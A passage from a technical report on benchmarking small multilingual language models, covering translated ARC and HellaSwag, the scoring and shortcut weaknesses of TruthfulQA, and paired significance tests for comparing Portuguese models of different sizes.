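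This is one native test in one language. CMMLU also differs from MMLU in its questions, not just in how they came to be in Chinese, and with only 30 models some of the difference may be chance. The results for other translated tests point the other way. The Okapi version of ARC had a correlation of 0.82 in Chinese, higher than CMMLU's. Across Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and HellaSwag reached 0.68 to 0.81 in the languages with a reported figure. (Wu and colleagues attribute these translations to Google Translate, while other accounts name ChatGPT.)

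The EU20 team found something similar with 17 models. Scores on its Polish HellaSwag correlated at 0.85 with the Polish votes, while scores on the English original correlated at only 0.43 with the English votes. A translation is unlikely to measure commonsense better than the original, so the English correlation may be lower because models had seen the test in training, as the team suggests.

These correlations show that translated ARC and HellaSwag can separate strong chat models from weak ones. But a generally better model tends to score higher on the tests and win more votes, so the correlations don't show that the tests measure science or commonsense.

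### Which uses the faults damage

A single score, such as "45% on Ukrainian ARC-Challenge", can easily be several points off because of the translation, so comparing it with an English score does not reliably show how much ability a model loses by working in Ukrainian.

Rankings within one language are more reliable than comparisons across languages, provided that every model answers the same translation, because any translation faults then affect all the models. A lead of five or more points on ARC-Challenge is unlikely to depend on the translation, but a lead of two points might. Scores from different translations should not appear in the same table, even when both are labelled "ARC-Challenge, 25-shot".

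Translation problems affect comparisons between languages most, because translation quality varies by language. Gemma-3-4B scored 3.9 points higher on HellaSwag in Romanian than in Ukrainian with the old translations, but 1.1 points lower with the new ones. Rajaee and colleagues found that machine translation mostly preserves the ranking of languages, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, but the languages they compared often had widely different scores. For languages whose scores differ by only a few points, Barth and Rehm's objection is right.

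### Whether this applies to small base models

Most of this evidence comes from larger models. The smallest model in the retranslation study is instruction-tuned and has 4 billion parameters, and the Latvian study used only leading models. The EU20 paper includes EuroLLM-1.7B, which averages 46.9% on ARC and 48.5% on HellaSwag across 21 languages, but the paper does not report how a better translation would change those scores.

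Small models probably lose fewer points to bad translations because they have fewer to lose. Suppose that a share f of the questions is so badly translated that every model has to guess. A model that would otherwise score a per cent then scores:

(1 − f) × a + f × 25

For Gemma-3-4B to fall from 45.3% to 41.7% on Ukrainian ARC-Challenge, f would have to be about 18%. The same faults would lower a score of 30% by only about one point. They would also shrink the gap between any two models by 18%, which is a problem when the gap is only a few points.

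Grammatical clues could have the opposite effect. A small model often learns grammar long before it learns much science, so a larger part of its score above chance may come from ruling out options that don't fit the sentence grammatically. No study here measured this.

The closest evidence for small models comes from the Spanish and English models that Janeiro and colleagues trained on the same facts. At 1 billion parameters, the Spanish model scored only about a point below the English one on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, so the Spanish versions of the tests cannot have lowered its scores much. But its training text was machine-translated, which may have made it unusually good at translated questions. Spanish is also one of the easiest languages to translate into.

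Portuguese developers could settle much of this with one test. Native speakers would correct all 1,172 questions and their answer options in the machine-translated ARC-Challenge, and the developers would run the eight Portuguese models on both versions. If the corrections changed whether a model was right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the change in its score would be about 0.9 points, small enough to detect an effect like the one in Ukrainian. If all the models gained about the same, the published rankings would still hold and only the absolute scores would need correcting.

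A simpler check for grammatical clues would be to score the options with only the last word of each question, such as "pelo", and again with no question at all. If accuracy were higher with the last word, the translation would contain clues to the answers. Developers could then rewrite those questions before testing more models.

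## Whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness in small models

Many of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are claims people often repeat, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues call them imitative falsehoods, because a model can pick them up by learning to predict human text well. Ignorance lowers a model's score on ARC and HellaSwag but can raise it on TruthfulQA, since a model that has never learned a misconception is less likely to repeat it.

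### The questions and the two scores

Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves. They tested a first batch on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not test. The questions are short, with a median of nine words, and cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories.

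In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence and people judge whether it is truthful, meaning that it asserts nothing false. A model that always wrote "No comment" would score 100%, so the judges also record whether each answer is informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered a sample of 250 questions. Of those answers, 94% were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative.

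Developers of small models mostly use the multiple-choice versions, which need no judge. The harness runs these in the cloze formulation. For a question q with reference answers a, there are two scores:

- **MC1:** 1 if the single true option has the highest log P(a | q), otherwise 0
- **MC2:** the sum of P(a | q) over the true answers / the sum of P(a | q) over all answers

According to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), an MC1 question has four or five options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 20% to 25%. An MC2 question usually has several true answers. The table shows an example with invented log-likelihoods for the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?"

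| Answer | True? | Log-likelihood | Probability (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular happens | yes | −10.0 | 45 |
| Your joints make a popping noise | yes | −11.0 | 17 |
| You may develop arthritis | no | −9.5 | 75 |
| Your knuckles will grow larger | no | −12.0 | 6 |

The false arthritis answer is the most probable, so the model scores 0 on MC1 whichever of the two true answers is used as the correct option. Its MC2 score is (45 + 17) / (45 + 17 + 75 + 6), or 43%.

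MC2 has no fixed chance level. If a model gives every answer the same probability, its score is the share of answers that are true, which is 50% in this example. A score of 50% may therefore be no better than chance on MC2, even though it would be excellent on MC1. Reports that label a score only "TruthfulQA" don't specify which metric they used. The 51.8% for the base version of EuroLLM-9B is probably MC2, because small base models rarely get far above 30% on MC1.

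Neither score adjusts for answer length, and many reference answers are long. The true answer Lin and colleagues actually give for this question is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot." If the extra words lowered its log-likelihood from −10.0 to −13.0, its probability would fall to about 2 per million and the MC2 score would drop from 43% to 19%, even though the meaning hasn't changed.

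### Why larger models seemed less truthful

In the original experiments, the larger models in most model families wrote fewer true answers than the smaller ones, a pattern Lin and colleagues call inverse scaling. The table shows the percentages for GPT-3 with the standard prompt, for UnifiedQA, a family of models fine-tuned to answer questions, and for GPT-3 with the "helpful" prompt, a prompt written to encourage truthful answers.

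| Model | Parameters (billions) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.06 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 175 | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

Much of the decline comes from small models giving answers with no content. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Among informative answers, the share that are true barely changes with size: 20%, 22%, 20% and 19% from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest. UnifiedQA with 60 million parameters matches the best truthfulness score of a model almost 3,000 times its size, but only 8% of its answers are both true and informative.

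Empty answers can't fully explain why smaller models scored higher, because larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, where models don't write answers. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the model with 6 billion parameters scored 12 points below the one with 125 million. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models were more truthful on these control questions in every family, so the form of the questions doesn't explain their lower scores on the originals. Still, no model did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, so its scores reflected different kinds of failure more than different degrees of truthfulness.

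The trend did not hold in results that Lin and colleagues later added for newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, whose multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes. The rise was slow at first, and extrapolating from OpenAI's results would have given a model with 10²⁰ parameters a score of only 48%. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now usually score highest, and that scores seem to improve with size even among base models.

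Together, these results suggest that a model's score may fall and then rise as it learns more, because it starts by guessing, then learns popular claims, and later learns that some of them are false. A small model could be anywhere on this curve, and two models at different points on it can have the same score.

### Sixteen models near chance

In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested their own 1.3-billion-parameter model, TransWebLLM, alongside 15 others with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows English scores, in per cent, for eight of these models. The TruthfulQA scores appear to be MC1.

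| Model | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriTeVa | 1.0 | 30.9 | 25.2 |
| mGPT | 1.3 | 49.0 | 23.3 |
| BLOOM | 1.1 | 54.6 | 25.6 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 64.2 | 22.8 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 68.0 | 22.3 |
| EuroLLM | 1.7 | 71.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemma | 2.6 | 77.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 80.5 | 29.3 |

Across all 16 models, ARC-Easy scores range from 30.9% to 80.5%, but TruthfulQA scores range only from 21.9% to 29.3%. The correlation between the two is about 0.1. AfriTeVa, a model for African languages, scores barely above chance on ARC-Easy's English science questions, but 3.3 points higher than Gemma on TruthfulQA.

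That lead means very little. Excluding the two Qwen models, the TruthfulQA scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is less than the 1.5-point standard error of a single score on 817 questions, so chance alone could explain all the differences between the other 14 models. The Qwen models are clearly ahead, at 29.0% and 29.3%, but the reason is unclear. They may have learned more facts, or their training data may have included the test, as happened with some models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

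A chance-level score can also hide a lot of learning. Suppose that a model knows the truth on a share t of the questions, prefers the misconception on a share m, and guesses on the rest with a 22% chance of success. Its expected score is:

t + 0.22 × (1 − t − m)

A model that guesses on every question scores 22% on average. A model that has learned the true answer to 20% of the questions and the misconception on 60%, and guesses on the rest, averages 24.4%. AfriTeVa may be closer to the first case and Gemma to the second, but we can't tell from their TruthfulQA scores.

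The same problem is more obvious in the Welsh results of Wang and colleagues. TinyLlama, trained mainly on English, scores 26.4% on the Welsh ARC-Easy, little better than guessing, and 28.0% on the Welsh TruthfulQA. BritLLM, which was trained for the languages of Britain, scores 40.4% on ARC-Easy but 24.1% on TruthfulQA, the lowest of all the models. By these scores, TinyLlama would be more truthful than BritLLM in Welsh, even though it can hardly read the language.

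Including such a test in an average can hide real progress. Wang and colleagues compared the original TransWebLLM with a version trained on additional data. In Swahili, the newer version gained 6.1 points on ARC-Challenge and improved on three other tests, but lost 11.9 points on TruthfulQA. Its five-test average rose by only 0.04 points, from 44.44% to 44.48%. Without TruthfulQA, it would have risen by 3.0 points. The newer version may have learned more misconceptions, or the prompt or the style of the answers may have affected its TruthfulQA score.

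### The examples behind the "0-shot" label

Most reports describe TruthfulQA as 0-shot, although the harness puts six questions with answers in every prompt. Lin and colleagues call a prompt "zero-shot" if it contains no questions from TruthfulQA itself. This definition allows their standard prompt, which contains trivia questions that differ from the test in style and content. They warn against using TruthfulQA questions as examples because they suspect this would make a model look more truthful than it is.

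In other languages, the harness can break this rule. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English documents and their French translations. Their prompts for the English TruthfulQA contained only the six fixed examples. For the French version, the harness kept these in English and added five more from the French dataset. TruthfulQA has no separate training portion, so these five presumably came from the test questions.

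The table gives average scores in per cent over 12 results, from four ways of training at three stages.

| Test | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 52.2 | 47.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 23.2 | 26.3 |

The models score higher in French than in English on TruthfulQA in all 12 results, although they do no better in French on ARC-Challenge and worse on HellaSwag. The extra examples are a likely reason, since they show a model what kind of answer should follow. The French version also has 787 questions instead of 817, but leaving the other 30 out of the English version would raise the English average by only 0.9 points, even if the models had answered them all incorrectly. Translation could account for some of the rest by making true answers shorter or false ones less natural.

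This does not affect Huang and colleagues' comparisons between models in one language, because every model saw the same examples. But a reader comparing the two columns might conclude that the models were more truthful in French. A fair comparison would use the same number of examples in both languages, translate the six fixed ones, and exclude test questions from the examples. Printing a complete French prompt would show whether the harness attaches the six fixed examples to each of the five added questions as well as to the test question, which would make them appear six times.

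### Choosing the answer without the question

Lin and colleagues wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another, to cover the different ways in which a model might phrase a reply. This causes trouble when a prompt lists the answers together. If three options are different ways of predicting bad luck after a mirror breaks and the fourth is that the glass shatters, the fourth must be right, since only one option can be correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree using rules like this could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. (TurnTrout is the online name of Alex Turner, an AI researcher.)

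In response, Evans and colleagues published a version with two options per question, one true and one false. They chose the false option by hand to match the misconception and kept it similar to the true one in format and length where they could. They doubt that earlier models had exploited the paraphrases much, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the full list. That argument is weak by itself, since having only two options raises the chance level to 50%. Their finding that models perform similarly on the two versions is better evidence, but they still recommend the new one because future models may exploit the paraphrases.

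Small base models tested in the cloze formulation can't look for the odd one out, but the style of the answers can still affect their scores. In September 2026, *Judging by the cover* audited the two-option version of TruthfulQA with a simple statistical classifier that used only six surface features, including word count, hedging and whether an answer begins with a negation. It picked out true answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 25% of true answers begin with a negation such as "No", but only 6% of false ones do.

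These cues could lower or raise a small model's score. True answers tend to be slightly longer, which puts them at a disadvantage when scores are not adjusted for length, so a model might score below chance without having learned any misconceptions. But a few examples from the test could make "No" more probable as the first word of an answer, which would favour true answers regardless of what the model knew.

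Models that train on TruthfulQA can learn the style of its true answers. *Judging by the cover* trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on new questions whose false answers had the style of true ones. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time. When trained on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, in which the six features hardly reveal the true answers, it reached 45.0%. The cleaned set ranks 14 open models in nearly the same order as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915. It is the better choice for a new English test, although having fewer questions makes its scores less precise.

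A model may not use a shortcut even if one exists. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this point and also shows how hard shortcuts are to remove. A model fine-tuned on the options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Developers can check their own models by removing the question from the prompt and scoring the TruthfulQA answers again. If accuracy hardly changes, the score has little to do with how the model responds to the question.

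### American misconceptions in other languages

Good translations of TruthfulQA exist for some languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) presents professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. *Uhura* (2024) covers African languages including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, and *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) lists Uhura's translations as human. For *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), GPT-4 translated the test into eight languages and three native speakers checked each translation. They judged 96.4% accurate, and the team corrected the errors it found.

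But an accurate translation may no longer test an imitative falsehood. A false answer belongs in TruthfulQA because it is common in the text that models are trained on, and Lin and colleagues chose more than half of the questions by testing them on GPT-3, which was trained mostly on English. The questions include which relatives you may not marry in California, what anyone in the US may legally carry, and whether Senator Ted Cruz has a secret identity. Few Nepali texts are likely to repeat the joke that Cruz is the Zodiac Killer. A model trained on Nepali may avoid that answer because the joke was not in its training data, or choose it because the data contained nothing about Cruz. Neither result shows whether the model repeats false claims that are common in Nepal.

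*Truth Knows No Language* tested 12 models with human judges, multiple-choice scores and judgements by other language models. The models' truthfulness varied less between languages than the researchers had expected. Questions about universal topics seemed easier than those that depend on a particular place or time. The language-model judges agreed more closely with the human judges than the multiple-choice scores did.

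Thellmann and colleagues found a similar weakness in EU20, their machine-translated collection. Across 17 models, TruthfulQA scores correlated at only 0.34 to 0.45 with users' votes in German, French and Spanish, and the German and French correlations were not statistically significant. For ARC in German, the correlation was 0.82. Users vote for the answer they prefer, which isn't necessarily the truer one, so even a good truthfulness test might correlate weakly with their votes. Still, the difference from ARC is large enough to be a reason for caution about the TruthfulQA scores.

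The TruthfulQA scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also changed little between languages. Its accuracy was 60% in English, 58% in Latvian and 62% in Swedish, while its accuracy on ARC fell from 80% in English to 64% in Latvian. This could mean that the model is about equally truthful in these languages, which would fit the findings of *Truth Knows No Language*. It could also mean that when the model knows a language less well, it loses correct answers and misconceptions at about the same rate.

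### What a small model would need

TruthfulQA is most useful for showing what instruction tuning has changed. Evans and colleagues point out that base models score well below chat models that do equally well on general tests such as MMLU, so further training seems to improve something those tests don't measure. Similarly, instruction tuning raised EuroLLM-9B's TruthfulQA score but not its ARC score. The questions also require no specialist knowledge, and each has a source for its true answers, so developers can understand the failures by reading them. A team that turns a small base model into a chatbot has good reason to run the test before and after, with the same prompt.

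The present multiple-choice scores are of little use for comparing small base models, and including them in an average adds mostly noise. A better test would separate ignorance from false belief, and the control questions that Lin and colleagues wrote provide a way to do this. Each misconception question could be paired with a question of the same form about a plain fact, with two options for both. The table shows how three invented models might score, in per cent.

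| Model | Plain facts | Misconceptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | Guesses on both |
| B | 85 | 40 | Has learned some of the misconceptions |
| C | 85 | 85 | Knows the facts and rejects the misconceptions |

A test that covers only misconceptions would rank model A above model B simply because A has learned less. The controls would show developers that A's score is not a sign of truthfulness.

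The two options should also be similar in length and style. Where this is impossible, developers could apply the mutual-information rule used for ARC, comparing the true answer t with the false answer f after the question q and after a neutral prompt u:

[log P(t | q) − log P(f | q)] − [log P(t | u) − log P(f | u)]

A positive result means the question makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one. The second bracket removes the model's general preference for short answers or familiar phrases. It does not remove every style cue, because a model may have learned that questions of a certain kind usually get the answer "No".

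The misconceptions should come from the language community whose text the model was trained on. Developers of small models have an advantage because they often built the training corpus themselves and can search it. For Arkios, native speakers could list false claims they hear in Nepal, and the developers could count how often the Nepali corpus repeats or corrects each one. If the model favours a claim that often appears in its corpus but answers the matching control correctly, that would be good evidence of an imitative falsehood.

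Instruction-tuned models should write their own answers as well as rank four given ones, because users will read the answers these models write. Native speakers could judge a few hundred of the written answers for truth and informativeness, and their judgements could help check whether an automatic judge works in the language. The report should give the share of answers that are both true and informative. Otherwise a small model could get a high score with true but uninformative answers, such as "You smash a mirror" when asked what happens if you smash a mirror.

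## What the scores can say about models of different sizes

Without TruthfulQA, developers of small base models are left mainly with ARC and HellaSwag. A gap between two models' scores may be due to chance, and even a real gap may have little to do with size. The ten-model Portuguese comparison by Menezes and colleagues is a good case to examine because they ran all the models in one set-up, tested some of the gaps for significance and released the models' answers to individual questions.

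### Standard errors and paired tests

An accuracy of p on n questions has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p) / n). The Portuguese ARC-Challenge appears from the published percentages to have 1,170 questions, two fewer than the English one, so a score of 27% on it has a standard error of 1.3 points. On a test with 500 questions, like the Arkios test that Regmi and colleagues withdrew, the same score would have a standard error of 2.0 points.

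If two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 1.9 points. Manacá-1B scores 27.2% and Tucano-2b4 30.9%, so the gap of 3.7 points is about two standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large 5% of the time (p = 0.05).

But the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. McNemar's test uses this by counting only the questions on which exactly one model is right:

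statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that only the first model answers correctly, and c is the number that only the second does. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so b and c should be about equal. A statistic above 3.84 means p is below 0.05.

Suppose two models disagree on 231 questions, with the better one correct on 137 of them and the other on 94, a difference of 43. McNemar's statistic is then 43² / 231, or about 8.0, and p is about 0.005. This closely matches the real comparison between Manacá-1B and Tucano-2b4, where the gap is also 43 questions and Menezes and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0047. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 480 questions. Because the real models disagree on fewer, the standard error of their gap is 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

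Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap misses many real differences. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 76.90% ± 0.82 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 78.25% ± 0.74 for one with 2 billion. These intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 1.35 points, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.00 that excludes zero. In *XDecideBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the model that looked best in English was significantly behind another model by a paired test in 56 of 232 comparisons, but only 22 comparisons had separate intervals that didn't overlap.

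Even with a paired test, ARC-Challenge has too few questions to detect small differences between models. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, their true gap has to be about 3.7 points for the paired test to detect it 80% of the time. Detecting a one-point gap at the same rate would take almost 16,000 questions. HellaSwag has roughly 10,000, so the smallest gap it can detect at that rate is about 1.3 points.

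### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the differences reported as significant. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) combines this method with McNemar tests and finds no significant differences between models whose scores are nearly equal.

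Whether a borderline result counts as significant can depend on how many comparisons the correction covers. Menezes and colleagues do not appear to correct their p-values. Their result for Tucano-2b4 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the nine ARC comparisons that involve Manacá-1B (threshold 0.0056), but not after a correction for all 27 paired tests in their table (threshold 0.0019).

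Gaps between larger models in a ranking can also be too small to be statistically significant. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, correcting for the 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. Chandrahas released a program for such tests that reads the output of EleutherAI's harness, so a developer who has saved a model's answer to each question can run the tests with little extra work.

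### The claim about models below 2 billion parameters

The eight models below 2 billion parameters form 28 pairs. Menezes and colleagues published paired tests for only the seven that include Manacá-1B, so their claim that no two of these models differ significantly on ARC-Challenge goes well beyond their tests.

The published scores are enough to refute the claim. Tucano-1b1 answers 347 questions correctly (29.7%) and mGPT-1b3 answers 280 (23.9%), a difference of 67. The number of questions that only one model gets right is at most 347 + 280 = 627, which happens if the two are never right on the same question. McNemar's statistic is then at its smallest, 67² / 627 = 7.2 (p ≈ 0.007), so the difference is significant at the 5% level however the answers overlap.

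The difference probably also remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 28 pairs. For that, the two models must disagree on no more than about 460 items, roughly the number expected from two unrelated models with these scores. Most pairs of language models disagree less often. Counting the disagreements in the released answers would settle the question.

The result of one of the seven tests that Menezes and colleagues did run is also less certain than it looks. Manacá-1B leads mGPT-1b3 by 38 questions in the table of accuracies, but by only 33 in the table of paired tests. They report that the gap is not significant. For that to be true of a lead of 33, the two models must disagree on at least about 280 questions. For a lead of 38, the models would have to disagree on more than about 375.

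Tucano-1b1 scores more than three standard errors above chance on ARC-Challenge, although Menezes and colleagues describe chance-level scores as normal for Portuguese base models of about a billion parameters. The screening by Corrêa and colleagues also found that scores on the test reflect progress fairly early in training. Their newer Tucano2-0.6B, with 0.67 billion parameters, scores 37.0% with five examples. ARC-Challenge is hard for small Portuguese models, but well-chosen training text can raise a model's score well above chance.

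### Sizes within one family

One team designed the four Tucano models as a series, so comparing them is the best way to look for an effect of size. The table lists them with Manacá-1B in order of training compute, using the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens. The scores are percentages from Menezes and colleagues, and the Tucano token counts are from Corrêa and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Compute (10²⁰ operations) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
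|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano-160m | 0.16 | 169 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 33.6 |
| Manacá-1B | 1.72 | 42 | 4.3 | 27.2 | 41.6 |
| Tucano-630m | 0.63 | 211 | 8.0 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Tucano-1b1 | 1.10 | 250 | 16.5 | 29.7 | 44.2 |
| Tucano-2b4 | 2.40 | 515 | 74.2 | 30.9 | 48.6 |

Within the Tucano family, both scores rise with every increase in size. On ARC-Challenge, no step adds more than 2.5 points, but the smallest and largest models are 5.8 points apart, about three standard errors. On HellaSwag, every step adds at least four points, far more than its standard error. Corrêa and colleagues found the same order with five examples per question, although the last step on ARC-Challenge was 0.3 points instead of 1.2.

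The larger models were also trained on more text. Tucano-2b4 has 15 times as many parameters as Tucano-160m and was trained on three times as many tokens, so its training took 46 times as much compute. It also has roughly twice as many parameters as the next largest model and was trained on roughly twice as many tokens. We can't tell from the scores how much of its improvement over that model on HellaSwag came from size and how much from the extra text. To find out, the team would have to train both models on the same number of tokens.

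Manacá-1B shows how much the token count matters. It is larger than Tucano-1b1 but was trained on about a sixth as many tokens, and it scores 2.6 points lower on HellaSwag. (Menezes and colleagues put the difference in tokens at more than tenfold, which is true only of Tucano-2b4.) Manacá-1B looks slightly weak for its number of parameters but does well for its compute, since it beats Tucano-630m on HellaSwag with about half as much compute.

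Luck in training is another source of error, which McNemar's test does not measure. The test compares two finished models, but a claim about size is about what would happen if a team trained such models again. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained English models with 1 billion parameters three times on each of 25 text collections, changing only the random seed. For some collections, the standard deviation between runs was as high as two points on most tests. At that level, two runs of the same recipe would typically end up almost three points apart. The differences of one to three points on ARC-Challenge between successive Tucano models are therefore weak evidence about size, even where a paired test shows a significant difference.

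### Equal sizes, different training

Models of equal size can still differ in several other ways. Manacá-1B leads both GlórIA-1b3 and mGPT-1b3 by about 16 points on HellaSwag, and Menezes and colleagues consider this the comparison that isolates the value of training on Brazilian Portuguese. GlórIA was trained on European Portuguese, and its 35 billion tokens are close to Manacá-1B's 42 billion. But the models also differ in tokenizer, architecture and sources of text, so the lead can't be credited to the variety of Portuguese alone.

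GlórIA's score may also be wrong. Menezes and colleagues measured 25.8% on HellaSwag, which is chance level, using ten examples, while Corrêa and colleagues measured 36.4% using five. Sampling error can't explain a difference of more than ten points, and the two teams' HellaSwag scores for the Tucano models agree to within half a point. Perhaps ten examples made the prompt too long for GlórIA to handle. Running it with five examples in Menezes and colleagues' set-up would test this. Until then, Manacá-1B's lead over GlórIA could be as small as five points. Menezes and colleagues report the lead as statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a fault in the set-up.

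Tucano2-0.6B and Qwen3-0.6B-Base are nearly equal in size but differ greatly in training data. Tucano2-0.6B was trained on 408 billion tokens, mostly Portuguese, and Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens in many languages, almost 90 times as many. Corrêa and colleagues also made a third model by replacing Qwen3's tokenizer with their own and training the modified model on another 50 billion tokens of Portuguese. The table shows the Portuguese scores of all three in per cent.

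| Test | Tucano2-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B after more Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 37.0 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag | 47.7 | 40.3 | 48.4 |
| CALAME (last word of a passage) | 57.6 | 46.0 | 58.7 |
| Global PIQA (everyday physics) | 79 | 54 | 74 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.2 | 43.5 | 39.7 |
| Belebele (reading) | 26.2 | 65.0 | 53.9 |

Whether Tucano2 or Qwen3 does better depends on the test. They tie on ARC-Challenge, Tucano2 is 7.4 points ahead on HellaSwag, and Qwen3 is 16.4 points ahead on MMLU. Part of Qwen3's lead on MMLU and Belebele probably comes from its skill at answering with a letter, which both tests required.

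The third model helps explain the HellaSwag result. Replacing Qwen3's tokenizer lowered its score from 40.3% to 34.8%, and training on additional Portuguese text then raised it to 48.4%, slightly above Tucano2's. Its ARC-Challenge score ended up almost unchanged, while its MMLU and Belebele scores fell. Portuguese HellaSwag scores therefore seem to depend heavily on how much good Portuguese text a model was trained on, and MMLU scores on something that Qwen3 gained from its far larger training set.

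Even with the same parameter count, a multilingual model and a Portuguese one are only roughly comparable, because the multilingual model uses more of its parameters to store vocabulary and has fewer left for everything else. Qwen3's tokenizer has about 151,000 tokens, many of them useless in Portuguese. Switching to a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 tokens removed about 0.1 billion parameters, a sixth of the model.

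### Averages corrected for chance

A single average hides such differences, and a raw average also makes weak models look better than they are, because guessing already earns 25% on a test with four options. Corrêa and colleagues use a corrected average, which sets chance level to 0 and a perfect score to 100 on every test. For N tests, it is:

corrected average = (1/N) × Σ 100 × (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

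In the comparison by Menezes and colleagues, Tucano-2b4 scores 30.9% on ARC-Challenge and 48.6% on HellaSwag, a raw average of 39.7%. After correction for guessing, the two scores fall to 7.9 and 31.5, and the average to 19.7. Tucano-160m's average falls from 29.3% to 5.7. The larger model's raw average is about a third higher than the smaller model's, but its lead over guessing is more than three times as large.

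Correcting for chance changes the size of the gaps between models, but it can change their order only when the tests have different chance levels. Global PIQA questions have two options, so the chance level is 50% and the correction doubles every gap on that test, including gaps due to luck. On the five tests of the Easy Set, the corrected average is 40.3 for Tucano2-0.6B and 26.4 for Qwen3-0.6B. Ten of the 13.9 points between them come from Global PIQA, which has only 100 questions. On the other four tests, Tucano2-0.6B leads by an average of 4.8 points.

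The correction can also turn a failure to follow the answer format into a large negative score. GlórIA scores between 2.5% and 4.7% on three Brazilian exams for which the models had to write their answers, far below chance. It probably failed to produce answers in the required form. These results lower its Hard Set average to −15.4 and put it last of the 27 models overall, behind a 0.16-billion-parameter model that it beats on all five Easy Set tests.

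### Small models against large ones

When models differ greatly in size, the difference in their scores is usually clear. Sabiá-7B scores about 16 points higher than Tucano-2b4 on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a gap many times the standard error. But Sabiá-7B is Meta's Llama with further training in Portuguese, so the two models differ in training text as well as size.

A smaller model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. Corrêa and colleagues made a 1.5-billion-parameter model by continuing to train Qwen3-1.7B on Portuguese. The table compares it with Curió-7B, a Portuguese model with 7 billion parameters.

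| | Tucano2-qwen-1.5B | Curió-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (billions) | 36,100 | 2,150 |
| Compute (10²² operations) | 36.8 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 56.3 | 67.6 |
| MMLU (%) | 54.0 | 40.8 |

The smaller model ties with the larger one on ARC-Challenge, trails by 11 points on HellaSwag and leads by 13 on MMLU. It also took about four times as much compute to train, so these scores don't show what a model with 7 billion parameters gains from its size. They are still useful to someone choosing between the two models, since the smaller one is cheaper to run.

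### Why steady gains can look sudden

Small models often score near 25% on a hard test, while a somewhat larger one scores much higher. Magnusson and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) suggesting that accuracy can jump this way even while a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, improves predictably. The jump therefore may not mean that the ability appears suddenly at a certain size.

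A model earns nothing for coming closer to the right answer until that answer overtakes the best wrong one. Suppose that five models of increasing size take a test on which luck alone gets a quarter of the questions right. On the others, the log-likelihood of the correct answer starts an average of 3 below that of the best wrong answer and improves by 1 with each model. If this margin varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

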